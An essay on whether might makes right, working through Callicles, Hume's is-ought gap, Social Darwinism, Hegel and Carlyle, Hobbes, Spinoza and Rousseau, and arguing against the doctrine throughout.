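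Callicles thinks superior people should have a larger share, and he eventually explains that they should let their appetites grow as large as possible and then satisfy them. He also agrees that pleasure is the good, which fits badly with his admiration for courage. Cowards and fools often enjoy themselves as much as anyone. If pleasure is the good, and having good things makes people good, then a happy coward is as good as a hero. Callicles then says that of course some pleasures are better than others, which he had denied a little earlier.

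Socrates also thinks that Callicles has misread nature by looking at predators instead of the proportions of the whole. Wise men say that friendship, order, temperance and justice hold heaven and earth together, which is why they call the universe an order. Callicles recommends grabbing more than one's share, Socrates tells him, "because you neglect geometry".

This shows that nature offers more than one model. But Socrates' model is open to the same doubt as Callicles'. Planets have no temptation to leave their courses, and it is not obvious why a politician deciding how to treat his rivals should imitate their regularity any more than the habits of lions.

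### "Is" and "ought"

Most modern readers would object to an earlier step, the idea that observing nature can show what is just. They usually cite the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who remarked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality start by saying what is and is not the case, then suddenly switch to what ought and ought not to be. Hume said that since "ought" expresses something new, these writers should explain how they derived it from their claims about what is, but he had never seen one do so.

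Callicles moves from "the strong dominate the weak" to "it is right that they should". He could fill the gap by adding that whatever prevails in nature is right. But that is a moral principle, not something anyone has observed in lions or armies, and he would have to defend it as one. It would also justify the rule of the many in Athens, which he opposed, because they were prevailing there.

Socrates could hardly have objected, as Hume later did, that nature cannot show what is just, because his own argument against Callicles appeals to the order of the universe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all the ancient moralists appealed to nature, including Plato, Aristotle, the Epicureans and the Stoics. In the *Republic*, Plato even agrees with Callicles that it is natural and just for a superior few to rule the many, though he disagrees about who those few are and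 what they should want.

Philosophers still disagree about what Hume meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant reading in the twentieth century was that no "ought" follows logically from purely factual premises. Others think he denied only that people can demonstrate moral conclusions like theorems, which would leave open whether facts can make a moral conclusion probable.

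Even the logical claim that facts alone never entail a moral conclusion is harder to state than it looks, as Pigden (2025) explains in a review of Gillian Russell's philosophy book *Barriers to Entailment*. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior started from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either the English commonly drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot, since an "either-or" statement is true whenever one half of it is. If that is a moral statement, Prior has derived an "ought" from an "is". If it is not, one can combine it with another factual premise, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, and deduce from non-moral premises that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

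Callicles could use the same trick. "Xerxes is stronger than the Greeks" implies that either Xerxes is stronger or the Greeks ought to obey him. But this doesn't show that they ought to obey, because any statement, even a false one, could replace the second half. To conclude that they ought to obey, he would have to know that the "either-or" statement was true and that Xerxes was *not* stronger, which contradicts his premise.

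In *How to prove Hume's Law*, Russell (2021) proved a version of Hume's principle as one case of a more general theorem. Logicians represent what ought to happen by marking some possible worlds as ideal. Marking different worlds cannot make "Xerxes has the larger army" false, but it can make "Xerxes ought to rule Greece" false. Roughly, Russell shows that statements of the first sort never entail statements of the second, apart from idle cases like Prior's. In her book she also proves that statements about the past do not entail statements about the future. Pigden points out that nobody takes this to mean there are no facts about the future, so Hume's principle does not show that there are no moral facts.

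*What Kind of Is-Ought Gap is There* (2017) disagrees, arguing that we can set out our habits of reasoning to either forbid or permit the step from facts to norms, and that the choice is a practical one. This does not help Callicles much, because he would have to persuade people to permit the particular step from "he won" to "he ought to rule", and they would want to know what was good about permitting it.

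### The survival of the fittest

Darwin's theory of evolution provided new material for Callicles' argument. "Social Darwinism" is a later name for the view that struggle has improved living things and that societies should therefore let the strong prevail. Not all its supporters admired war. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", wanted the state to stop helping the poor but detested conquest.

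*Might is Right*, a racist and antisemitic rant, came out in Chicago in 1896 under the name Ragnar Redbeard. Parker writes in *Ragnar Redbeard and the Right of Might* that nobody is certain who Redbeard was, though the most likely candidate is a radical named Arthur Desmond. Redbeard argues that human beings made all moral codes and can unmake them, that Christianity has tamed a "once vigorous Northern race", and that nature punishes any people who try to live as equals. In an advertisement, his publisher added that victors in war are "naturally entitled to dominate" and that the defeated are equally entitled to servitude.

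Redbeard gave a shorter version of his argument in *Correspondence* (1900), the letters page of a magazine called *The Eagle and the Serpent*. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, had asked how anyone was to identify the superior people in a population and put them in charge. Redbeard replied that they identify themselves. No herd votes for its strongest bull, and a nation is only a herd, so "the victor is ruler by the very fact of his victory". He even claimed that "can" and "king" come from the same root. ("King" is probably related to "kin".)

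It may be true by definition that the victor rules. But a few lines later Redbeard says that conquest gives a "divine right to rule", a different claim that the bull does not support. The magazine's editors noticed the problem. They welcomed the letter, but explained that they meant only that the mighty *will* do what they please, not that they *may*, which gives up the claim about right.

Socrates' argument about the many also applies to Redbeard. He complains that the meek have enslaved the strong with commandments and constitutions. If they have, they won, and by his own test they are the superior people. He also writes that nobody ought to obey a contract unless he has personally agreed to it in a state of "unrestrained liberty". A conquered people has made no such agreement. So even if their conqueror were at liberty to rule them, they would have no duty to obey, and he would lack the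 claim-right his title was supposed to give him.

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, had already dealt with arguments of this kind in *Evolution and Ethics*, which began as a lecture in 1893. He accepted that nature is cruel but denied that this is a guide to how we should live. Evolution produced our immoral feelings as well as our moral ones, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". The fact that a feeling evolved therefore doesn't show whether we should act on it.

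Huxley also thought the word "fittest" had misled people because it sounds like "best". The fittest organisms are those that suit the conditions. If the northern hemisphere froze again, they might be lichens and the microscopic plants that turn snow red. If it grew much hotter, the Thames valley might suit only the creatures of a tropical jungle. Surviving in either climate would not show that an organism deserved to live there. In the same way, a ruthless man who flourishes in a lawless country has shown that he suits its conditions, but not that he deserves to rule it.

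These two points are enough to answer Redbeard. Huxley went further and said that goodness is opposed in all respects to what brings success in the struggle for existence. In his view, a decent society restrains self-assertion and tries to fit "as many as possible to survive", so ethical progress depends on fighting nature.

The Russian anarchist and naturalist Peter Kropotkin, in *Mutual Aid* (1902), thought that Huxley was wrong about nature. He had explored Siberia with a zoologist friend when both had recently read Darwin, and they looked in vain for fierce competition between animals of the same species. They saw animals struggling against the climate and often helping one another. He describes ants that regurgitate food for any hungry member of the nest and treat one that refuses as an enemy. At the Brighton Aquarium in 1882, he watched several large Molucca crabs trying to turn over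 another that had fallen on its back. They were still trying when he left more than two hours later. He concluded that the fittest animals are those that support one another, and cited Darwin's statement that the communities with the most sympathetic members would flourish best.

This is the right kind of answer to someone who says science has proved that life is a war of each against all. But like Socrates' answer, it disputes what nature is like, not whether nature should guide us. If zoologists had found that crabs usually leave each other to die, that would have weakened Kropotkin's argument but not Huxley's. Kropotkin also admits that different species of ants fight terrible wars. A conqueror could therefore accept *Mutual Aid* and conclude that his soldiers should help each other attack the next town.

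### Combat and the verdict of history

People have also looked for signs of right in the results of particular fights. In much of medieval Europe, courts allowed the parties to certain accusations and land disputes to settle them by combat, on the theory that God would give victory to the one who was telling the truth. This theory was nearly the opposite of might making right. A man accused of stealing a horse was guilty or innocent before he fought, and the fight was supposed to reveal which, because innocence would give him strength.

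Without divine help, combat shows who is better at fighting. In English land disputes the parties usually fought through champions, so the outcome could also depend on who had hired the better fighter. The practice survived in English law into the nineteenth century. In 1817 a jury acquitted Abraham Thornton of murdering Mary Ashford. When her brother used an old procedure to bring him back to court, Thornton offered to prove his innocence in battle, and in 1818 the judges held that he was entitled to do so. The brother, a much smaller man, declined to fight, and Thornton went free. Parliament abolished the procedure the next year.

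The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) treated the whole of history as medieval courts treated a duel, as a judgement on who was in the right. He called the history of the world the world's court of judgement, a line he borrowed from the poet Schiller. In the lectures published as *Hegel's Philosophy of History*, he said that Reason is the "absolutely powerful essence" and that nothing else reveals itself in the world. He thought the heroes who founded states were justified, however crude those states were, because people need a state to give their moral life a settled and public form.

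Hegel denied that this made history a verdict of mere might, and he was partly right. He justifies his heroes by the moral order that their states made possible, so a bandit who won just as many battles but founded nothing would have no such defence. But then the battles themselves neither justify the heroes nor show that Reason governs history. Hegel tells his listeners that philosophy has already proved that it does, and a listener who doubts the proof will see only a list of winners. History is also a strange court if, as he says, only peoples who have formed a state can come to our notice, because that excludes any people whom a conqueror destroyed before they had formed one.

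Thomas Carlyle, the Scottish historian and essayist, made a similar claim with less philosophical argument. In *Chartism* (1839), he discussed the French historian Augustin Thierry, who had written with sympathy about the Saxons whom the Normans conquered in 1066. Carlyle granted the Saxons some sympathy, but he wrote that might and right, though they differ "frightfully from hour to hour", prove identical if you "give them centuries to try it in". The Roman poet Lucan had said that the winning cause pleased the gods but the losing cause pleased Cato. Carlyle replied that the winning cause must eventually please Cato too.

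Carlyle thought that the Normans must have governed England "in some rather tolerable manner, or they would not have continued there". He did not think that winning at Hastings made them right. His reasoning has some merit, since a regime that everyone hates is hard to maintain, but terror can also keep a regime in power. Norman rule survived even though William the Conqueror's army burned villages and food stores across the north of England in the winter of 1069–70, and many thousands of people starved.

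It is also hard to say what would count as evidence against Carlyle's principle. In *Past and Present* (1843), he says that each fighter prospers according to his right "if you await the issue", but this leaves open how long to wait. Slavery in Brazil lasted for more than three hundred years. Someone applying this principle in 1800 could have concluded either that slavery had lasted long enough to be proved right, or that it was wrong and had not yet had time to fail. To choose between these conclusions, he would have needed some other way of judging slavery, and then he would not have needed to consider how long it had lasted.

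Abraham Lincoln reversed the proverb in a speech at the Cooper Union in New York in February 1860. He urged Republicans not to give way over the spread of slavery, and ended by saying, "Let us have faith that right makes might". In that faith, he said, they should dare to do their duty as they understood it. His listeners had to decide what was right without knowing who would win, so they could not judge by the outcome, as Carlyle does.

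Being right sometimes makes a side stronger. After Lincoln's government committed itself to emancipation, about 180,000 Black soldiers, many of them former slaves, served in the Union army, and they would not have fought for a government that meant to keep them enslaved. But if the side in the right always won, every defeated people would have deserved defeat. Lincoln avoided that reasoning in his second inaugural address, in March 1865. With the Union close to victory, he suggested that God had given the war to both North and South as a punishment for slavery.

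### Victory as evidence

Hume's principle does not rule out a modest version of Carlyle's view. A dark sky is evidence of rain, even though nobody can deduce the rain from it. Similarly, victory might be evidence that the winner was in the right if a just cause tends to attract allies or strengthen an army's resolve.

Suppose that the just side wins 55 out of every 100 wars, and that a red side and a blue side fight 200 wars, with red having the just cause in 100 of them and blue in the other 100. Red wins 55 of the wars in which it has the just cause and 45 of the wars in which blue does. Red therefore wins 100 wars in total, and has the just cause in 55 of them. Someone who hears only that red won one of these wars should raise his confidence that red was in the right from 50 percent to 55 percent.

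A single victory is weak evidence that the winner was in the right. Someone who was 90 percent sure that Melos was in the right should still be about 88 percent sure after learning that it lost. A run of victories would be stronger evidence. If one side won five wars over the same quarrel, and the results were independent, confidence in its cause should rise from 50 to about 73 percent. But real victories are seldom independent. If the same huge army won all five wars, its size would explain every victory, and the fifth would add very little evidence to the first.

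Victory can be evidence that a side was in the right only if being in the right is something other than winning. In the same way, a fever is evidence of an infection because doctors have other ways of finding infections. To find that the just side wins 55 wars out of 100, someone would have to study a large number of past wars and judge who was in the right in each without considering who won. They could ask who attacked, who broke a treaty and what each side meant to do to the other. If they instead counted the winner as just because it won, the just side would win 100 times out of 100, and they would know that without studying any wars.

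Nobody knows what share of real wars the just side wins, and it could be less than half. Aggressors can often choose when and whom to attack, and they tend to choose people they think they can beat. If the just side won only 45 wars in 100, a victory would be slight evidence that the winner's cause was unjust.

Even perfect evidence of who was right in a quarrel would not settle who should rule afterwards. A householder who fights off a burglar is in the right, but he does not gain the right to rule the burglar's family.

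## Right as nothing but power: Hobbes and Spinoza

Carlyle and Redbeard took strength as a sign that someone deserved to rule. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) and the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677) linked right to power without appealing to what anyone deserved. Hobbes held that a being whom nobody could resist would, for that reason alone, have a right to rule everyone. Spinoza held that everything in nature, whether a king or a fish, has exactly as much right as it has power.

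### A right that everyone has

Hobbes thought that everyone in the state of nature would have what he called the right of nature, the liberty to use their power however they judged best for staying alive. Since almost anything might help someone stay alive, he concluded that everyone would have a right to everything, even to rule everyone else.

In Hobbes's state of nature, the strong and the weak have the same natural right, because nobody has yet made a law or a promise that would take it away. This right may not cover everything a strong person can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Political Philosophy*, Hobbes excludes drunkenness and cruelty from it in *De Cive* (1642), because nobody could sincerely think they help with self-preservation, though he seems to drop this limit in *Leviathan* (1651).

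Rough equality of strength makes the right useless. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes points out that the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining forces with others. Suppose two farmers are both at liberty to plough the same field. If one sows wheat, the other can come at night and cut it. Such a liberty is worth only what its holder can get by force, and neither farmer can get much from a man as dangerous as himself. Hobbes had made the general point earlier in *The Elements of Law* (1640), where he wrote that equal powers "oppose, destroy one another".

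Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, argues that Hobbes at first identified people's power with their natural abilities, such as strength and wit, but later thought it depended largely on their relations with other people. This makes people's natural equality harder to believe in, because a man with five hundred armed followers is much more powerful than a man with none. But he depends on those followers, and any of them could kill him in his sleep.

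So everyone has a reason to give up the right to rule everyone else. Hobbes says that people do this by agreeing to set up a sovereign who will defend them, and that people who surrender to a conqueror make a similar agreement.

### Irresistible power

God has made no such agreement, so Hobbes has to explain God's right to rule in some other way. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, he derives that right from God's "irresistible power". He rejects the explanation many of his readers would have given, that God made us and we owe him obedience out of gratitude.

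Hobbes argues that everyone had a natural right to rule everyone else, but nobody was strong enough to use it, so people laid it aside for their own safety. Someone with irresistible power would have had no reason to lay it aside, because he could have defended himself and ruled the rest without their agreement, so he would still have it. Hobbes concludes that "the dominion of all men adhereth naturally" to anyone whose power is irresistible.

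God's power has a smaller role in this argument than the conclusion suggests. It explains why God never had to give up a right that, on Hobbes's account, everyone once had, but it is not the source of that right. Similarly, the richest person at an auction can keep bidding after the others have dropped out because she has more money, but everyone there had the same right to bid.

Hobbes illustrates the doctrine with the biblical story of Job, a good man whom God allows to lose his children, his wealth and his health. Job's friends conclude that he must have sinned. God rebukes them and accepts that Job is innocent, but defends what happened by asking Job where he was when God "laid the foundations of the earth". Hobbes takes this to mean that God's right to make people suffer comes from his power, not from their having done wrong. He adds that God also afflicts animals, which cannot sin.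 On Hobbes's view, then, Job's misfortunes are not evidence of what he deserves. The medieval judges who ordered trial by combat would have found this hard to accept, since they thought God would not let an innocent man lose.

No human ruler can use the argument, because no human being is irresistible. Callicles cites Xerxes as an example of natural superiority, but the commander of Xerxes' own bodyguard killed him.

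### Commands without a duty to obey

Hobbes says that God is properly a king only over people who believe that he governs the world and has given them commands. Stones and animals are not his subjects, because they cannot understand a command. Hobbes also excludes atheists and people who believe that God takes no interest in human affairs, and calls them God's enemies. But God's power extends over them too, so he apparently has a right to rule people who are not his subjects.

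Byron (2021), in *Hobbes on Submission to God*, explains how this is possible. In *Leviathan* Hobbes writes that "right is liberty". If so, God's right to rule is the freedom to do anything to anyone without wronging them, and it puts nobody under a duty. Hobbes says that people acquire obligations only through their own voluntary acts, such as making a promise, and he defines a law as a command to someone who already has an obligation to obey. So God does nothing wrong by commanding an atheist to show mercy, but the atheist has no obligation to obey. The atheist still has a prudential reason to be merciful, because Hobbes thinks that anyone who reasons well about how to live in peace will reach the same rule.

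On this account, people become God's subjects by submitting to him. Hobbes never explains how, so Byron pieces together an answer from scattered remarks. Byron suggests that people submit by acknowledging God's care for the world, either openly in words or tacitly by praying, worshipping or swearing an oath. Merely believing in God would not be enough, because Hobbes usually treats belief as involuntary.

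Byron finds a parallel in Hobbes's treatment of the death penalty. A sovereign has a right to condemn a man to death, but the man has no obligation to submit and may resist, because nobody can give up the right to defend his own life.

Hobbes argued in *De Cive* that omnipotence creates an obligation to obey. Byron points out that Hobbes left this argument out of both the English and Latin versions of *Leviathan*, which is good evidence that he had changed his mind. A sentence in chapter 31 fits this reading less well, because it says that "the kingdom over men" belongs to God because of his power, although Hobbes has just said that nobody is properly a king over people who do not acknowledge his commands. Byron could answer that power gives God the right to be king, and that people make themselves his subjects by acknowledging him. The text allows this answer, but Hobbes does not state it.

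If Byron is right, even infinite power gives its holder only a liberty. If the band at the well were irresistible, it would do no wrong by keeping the water, but a villager who tried to creep past the guards would do no wrong either, though she would fail. The Athenians told the Melians something similar, that resistance would be foolish. The Swiss jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui later attacked Hobbes for thinking that irresistible power could oblige anyone, a complaint that applies to *De Cive* but, on Byron's reading, not to *Leviathan*.

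In the state of nature the weak have this liberty too, because nobody has forbidden them anything, so power does not create it.

### Big fish and little fish

Hobbes's God gives commands, and some people disobey them. Spinoza, whom the Jewish community of Amsterdam had expelled in 1656, thought this was a childish picture of God. In his *Ethics*, which his friends published after his death, he argued that only one thing exists in its own right, and he called it God or nature. Everything else exists in it, roughly as a wave exists in the sea. This God does not stand outside the world and make laws that people can break.

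In *A Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), Spinoza argues that governments should let people think what they like and say what they think. In chapter 16, on the foundations of the state, he says that big fish eat little ones "by sovereign natural right", meaning that it is in their nature to do so. He applies the same principle to human beings, including sane and sensible ones. A fool who follows his desires acts with as much natural right as a wise man who follows reason, and has no more duty to be wise than a cat has to live like a lion. For Spinoza, natural right rules out only what nobody wants to do and nobody can do.

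Unlike Callicles, who also appealed to animals, Spinoza does not conclude that the strong deserve more than the weak. On his view, the little fish has as much right to dart under a rock as the big fish has to chase it, and if it gets away, its right extended that far.

The argument that follows is only a few lines long. Grey, in *The Metaphysics of Natural Right in Spinoza*, sets it out in these steps:

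1. Considered absolutely, nature has the same power as God.
2. God's right over everything is supreme.
3. Nature, considered absolutely, therefore has a supreme right to do whatever is in its power.
4. Nature's power as a whole is just the combined power of the individual things in it.
5. Each of those things therefore has a supreme right to do whatever is in its own power.

Grey notices that Spinoza's argument is missing a premise. Nature could share God's power without sharing his right, unless God's right and power are the same. Spinoza says in a later work that they are the same, so Grey adds this premise to the argument.

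### Wholes and parts

Even with that repair, Grey thinks the argument fails and that Spinoza should have seen why. It assumes that what is true of nature as a whole is also true of each thing in it. Some properties do pass from wholes to parts. If a bicycle weighs less than twenty pounds, so does its front wheel. Other properties do not, such as the bicycle's ability to carry someone across town.

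Spinoza might have thought that rights behave like weights, but the *Ethics* makes this hard to maintain. He says there that God never changes, although people change all the time, and that God alone is free in the strict sense of acting only from the necessity of his own nature, whereas people always depend on outside causes. He would have rejected an argument that people are unchanging, or strictly free, because nature is, so he needs a reason for treating right differently.

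Grey considers a possible defence based on the work of another Spinoza scholar, Don Garrett, who thinks that Spinoza gives finite things many of God's properties to a limited degree. A person might then have limited versions of God's freedom and God's right. Grey answers that a limited version of freedom is not the freedom God has. But Spinoza concludes that a fish has the very same property as nature, which is having as much right as it has power.

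Grey also objects that Spinoza uses "nature" sometimes for the single active cause of everything, which has no parts, and sometimes for the collection of things it produces. Spinoza credits nature with God's supreme right because nature, as the cause of everything, is God. But when he says that nature's power is the power of all individuals together, he must mean the collection. The argument works only if "nature" means the same thing in both claims.

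Spinoza offered a different argument in *Of Natural Right*, the second chapter of his unfinished *Political Treatise*. He starts from the idea that the definition of a natural thing does not guarantee that it exists. The definition of a horse, for example, does not guarantee that there are any horses, or that a horse alive today will be alive tomorrow. A horse therefore needs power to go on existing, just as it needed power to begin. No created power could supply this, because a created power would also need something to keep it going. So the power by which the horse exists and acts must be God's power. Since God's right is nothing but his power, the horse has as much right as it has power.

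This version does not mention wholes and parts or rely on two senses of "nature". Grey thinks it succeeds for anyone who accepts the *Ethics*. But hardly anyone else will accept that a horse's power *is* God's power. Spinoza knew this. In 1675 his correspondent Henry Oldenburg asked him to tone down the passages in which he seemed to confuse God with nature, and Spinoza answered that his view of God was very different from that of modern Christians.

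### Matheron's defence and Curley's doubts

The French scholar Alexandre Matheron thought that Spinoza's argument of 1670 was already sound. In a passage that Grey quotes, he admits that one can believe that all power comes from God without agreeing with Spinoza. A bishop could say that God lends a robber the strength to swing his club but not the right to use it. Matheron thinks the *Ethics* rules this out, because it holds that each of us is God in a particular, limited form, and that the strength by which we live and act is part of God's. God therefore does not lend us strength from outside and cannot withhold the right to use it. Given this view of God, Matheron calls Spinoza's conclusion "completely rigorous".

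His defence is good, but it depends on God's presence in each thing rather than on each thing being part of nature, so it is closer to the argument of the *Political Treatise* than to the one it is meant to defend. Grey and Matheron agree that someone who accepts the *Ethics* should accept Spinoza's conclusion, and disagree mainly about how well Spinoza argued for it in 1670.

The American philosopher Edwin Curley, as Grey reports, doubts that the 1670 argument could have persuaded the religious readers for whom Spinoza wrote it, though he does not question its logic. His reason is that Spinoza assumes, without arguing for it, that God's power is nature's power. Most writers on natural law would also have denied that God's right is nothing but his power. This is a serious problem for both versions, because Spinoza shows how everything else would get its right from God if right and power were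 the same thing in God, but does not show that they are. Someone who thinks, as Leibniz came to, that even God's actions are just for some reason other than his power can accept that the horse has God's power and still deny that it has a right.

Curley suggests a better argument in *Kissinger, Spinoza, and Genghis Khan* (1996). A natural law that limited what we may do would have to be a command from God. But a command makes sense only if the person who receives it could disobey, and nobody can disobey an omnipotent being. So God gives no commands, and no natural law forbids us anything.

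This argument does not require believing that a horse's power is God's. But it shows only that nothing is forbidden, not that the powerful are entitled to anything. It also assumes that only a commander could make an action wrong. Many people who do not believe in God think that torturing a child is wrong, and not because somebody ordered them not to do it.

### How rulers lose their right

When a friend asked how his politics differed from Hobbes's, Spinoza replied that he always kept natural right intact. Hobbes thought that people could give up most of their natural right by agreement, and would then have to obey the sovereign even when they no longer wanted to. Spinoza thought no agreement could do this. If a robber makes me promise to hand over my goods, Spinoza says, I have a natural right to pretend to agree and then break my word. He says I also have a right to break a sincere but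 foolish promise to eat nothing for twenty days. He thinks a promise binds only while keeping it is useful, so anybody who wants others to keep their promises should make sure that they would lose by breaking them.

The same goes for a people's promise to obey a king. Spinoza writes that a ruler keeps his right "only so long as he can maintain his power of enforcing his will". Suppose a king doubles the tax on salt. If everyone pays, whether out of love or fear, he has a right to the tax. If three provinces refuse and he cannot make them pay, he has no right to their money. Hobbes would have said that the provinces were breaking their agreement, while Spinoza would have said that the king had governed badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in the *Political Treatise*, Spinoza says a state's right shrinks as it gives more people cause to conspire against it, and that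 widespread disobedience is the state's own fault.

Spinoza argues that some orders are beyond any ruler's right because nobody could make people carry them out, such as an order to hate what they believe is good for them or not to mind insults. He uses the same reasoning to defend freedom of thought, since no government can fully control what people believe. The defence is weaker than it sounds, because Spinoza admits that rulers can do a great deal to influence beliefs and thinks the ruler with the most influence over his subjects' minds has the firmest hold on them.

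Curley explains that because individuals are roughly equal in power, even a ruler who relies on force needs some people who will carry out his threats without being threatened themselves. A king can use soldiers to frighten the farmers and guards to frighten the soldiers, but eventually he must rely on people who obey him for some reason other than fear.

Spinoza says that ordinary people also gain right by joining together, since two people who unite have more right than either had alone. A person facing everyone else alone has a natural right that is a "nonentity", in his view, because that person has no way to enforce it. Hobbes would have said that such a person has a right to everything but cannot use it.

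So the doctrine that seems to license tyrants also gives them a reason to govern well. Spinoza was confident that rulers would usually see this. He quoted the Roman philosopher Seneca's remark that nobody keeps up a violent rule for long, and he thought that a large democratic assembly would almost never agree on something irrational. But a ruler loses right only by provoking more resistance than he can put down. If a king persecutes a hundred families from an unpopular religion and everyone else approves, he loses no right. Spinoza accepted that a sovereign cannot wrong his subjects, because on his view wrongs exist only where there is law, and the sovereign makes the law.

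His remarks on treason are just as uncomfortable. He defines treason as an *attempt* to seize sovereign power. He explains that if the authorities waited for the attempt to succeed, it would often be too late to punish the traitor, who would by then be the rightful ruler.

The same thing happens between states. In 405 BC the Spartan commander Lysander expelled the Athenian colonists from Melos and brought back the surviving Melians. On Spinoza's account, the Melians had lost their right to the island when they lost the siege, and Lysander's fleet gave them a new one. Most people would say instead that he gave the island back to its owners.

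### A right that justifies nothing

Suppose soldiers take a farmer's cow, and he asks by what right they took it. He wants to know whether he has grounds for complaint. A follower of Spinoza can say only that they took it by natural right, which means that they were able to take it, as the farmer already knew.

Hobbes's right of nature was at least a liberty in the ordinary sense, which people can lose, for instance by making a promise. In Spinoza's sense, people have a natural right to do everything they actually do, including breaking their promises. The word therefore cannot distinguish what people may do from what they can do, which is its main use. According to the abstract of Matheron's essay *Spinoza and Property*, Spinoza's innovation was to conceive of right as a physical power and not a moral one. A critic could reply that a physical power is not a right.

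Several of Spinoza's readers accept that his "right" justifies nothing and think that this was his point. Justin Steinberg, whom Grey quotes, says that Spinoza wanted to "eviscerate" the traditional conception of rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly interprets Spinoza as denying that any standard of justice stands above nature, and calls it misleading to describe this as the view that might makes right. On this reading, people believe in ordinary rights because they imagine God as a king and human beings as exempt from the laws that govern everything else. Once they stop imagining this, they will see that rights were never anything but power. Astronomers corrected the ordinary idea of a sunset in much the same way when they explained that the earth turns, and they were still explaining sunsets.

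But people who learn that the earth turns can still use the word "sunset" to say when it will get dark. If the farmer accepts Spinoza's correction, he can no longer use the word "right" to say what the soldiers did to him. The correction is more like telling someone who fears witches that there are no witches, only old women. That may be true, but it doesn't explain what witches are.

Spinoza can still criticise the soldiers. He distinguishes acting by right from acting in the best way, and he calls actions good when they help people to preserve themselves and increase their power. The encyclopedia gives the example of Hernán Cortés, who on Spinoza's view conquered the Aztecs by right, though it does not follow that he should have. A state that lets its soldiers steal cows may grow weaker as the farmers come to hate it, and Spinoza would call that bad government. But he can say that the soldiers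 wronged the farmer only if the state's laws forbade the theft. He writes that where there is no state, anyone who does wrong does it "to himself, not to another".

Whether this is a correction or a loss depends on whether ordinary rights need a divine lawgiver, and Spinoza assumes that they do without showing it. If Spinoza is right, the soldiers lose as much as the farmer. The farmer doesn't owe it to them to leave the cow alone, and if he steals it back that night, they have no grounds for complaint either.

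## Why being forced is not being obligated

Most rulers want a farmer to think that he ought to hand over his cow, because they cannot always watch him and would rather not send soldiers every time. The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1712–1778) starts from this wish in *The Right of the Strongest*, a very short chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762). He says that nobody is strong enough to stay master for ever "unless he transforms strength into right, and obedience into duty".

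Rousseau denies that force can create an obligation, because being forced to do something is different from being obligated to do it. Threats force a woman to pay when they leave her no acceptable alternative. An obligation to pay still binds her even when she could refuse without being punished.

### Rousseau's two arguments

Rousseau does not see what moral effect force could have, since it is a physical power. People give way to it from necessity, or at most from prudence, so he asks in what sense giving way could be a duty. He then supposes that force does create right, and gives two arguments that the result is nonsense.

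Suppose a baron with forty soldiers seizes a bridge and demands a toll. One of Rousseau's arguments is about succession:

1. The baron has a right to the toll only because he is the strongest.
2. If someone stronger drives him out, the newcomer gains the right.
3. If a carter can safely refuse to pay, the baron's force does not reach her, so she may refuse.
4. A right that perishes whenever force fails is no right at all.

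The other argument is about redundancy:

1. While the soldiers are on the bridge, the carter pays because of the soldiers. She has no need of a duty to pay as well.
2. When the soldiers are away, nothing forces her to pay. If force was the only source of her duty, she no longer has one.
3. So the baron's "right" never gives her a reason to pay that his soldiers had not already given her.

Rousseau concludes that the word "right" "adds nothing to force". This is awkward for the baron, who wanted the carter to have a duty on the nights when he leaves the bridge unguarded, because his own theory implies that she has no duty on those nights.

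Defenders of monarchy liked to quote St Paul's instruction to obey the powers that be. Rousseau says that if this means giving way to force, it is good advice but unnecessary, because nobody will ever break it. He admits that all power comes from God, but says that all sickness does too, and nobody thinks this forbids us to call a doctor. An opponent could answer that God has commanded us to obey kings but has not commanded us to submit to sickness. The duty would then come from God's command and not from the king's power.

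Rousseau's last case is a brigand who surprises him at the edge of a wood and forces him at gunpoint to give up his purse. Rousseau asks whether his conscience would require him to hand over the purse if he could keep it. He expects us to say no, and he points out that the brigand's pistol is also a power.

### Titles that change hands

The succession argument is weaker than it looks, because a real right can end. George Foreman took the heavyweight title from Joe Frazier in 1973 and lost it to Muhammad Ali in 1974, but nobody concludes that he was never really the champion. Leases and terms of office run out too. So when Rousseau asks what kind of right perishes when force fails, the baron can answer that it is a right like Foreman's, which lasted until someone beat him.

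But this answer does not help the baron, because Ali's punches won him the title only under the rules of boxing, which award it for a certain kind of victory. If five men with iron bars had beaten Foreman in a hotel corridor, none of them would have become champion, although they would have used more force than Ali did. The rules cover who may challenge the champion, which blows are fair and how long a fallen man has to get up. The fighters and officials accepted them before the bell rang, and neither fighter could change them by hitting harder.

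The redundancy argument doesn't work against Ali's title either. Suppose that after losing to Ali, Foreman had locked the belt in his house, surrounded the house with guards and kept calling himself champion. He would have been wrong, even if nobody could make him stop. Ali's title therefore added something to his force, while the baron's "right" adds nothing to his.

If the people of the valley accepted a rule that the winner of a spring tournament collects the tolls for a year, the baron might win a right to them, and the carter might owe the toll even on an unguarded night. But she would owe it because of the accepted rule. Without such a rule, the baron has no more right to the toll than the men with iron bars.

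So the fact that a right can change hands does not refute it, and the objection must rest on the redundancy argument. Rousseau says that if we must obey by force, we don't need to obey because we ought. This does not show that force always rules out obligation, because a person can be both forced and obligated. A father who would go to prison for starving his child also ought to feed her, and he would still have that duty if the police stopped enforcing the law. The argument works against the baron because he has named force as the source of the carter's duty, so he has no other basis for it when the soldiers leave.

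The baron could deny that his right fades with his force. Rousseau assumes that "the effect changes with the cause", but some effects outlast their causes. A signature can create a debt that lasts for thirty years. Perhaps a victory likewise creates a lasting right, so that the carter owes the toll whether or not anyone is watching. Neither of Rousseau's numbered arguments refutes this version, but the example of the brigand does. If pointing a pistol once were enough, the traveller would still owe the purse after the brigand had lost the pistol, which nobody believes. The baron would have to explain why forty soldiers can create a lasting right when one pistol cannot. If he replies that he keeps the bridge in good repair, he is no longer appealing to force.

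### Burlamaqui's malignant power

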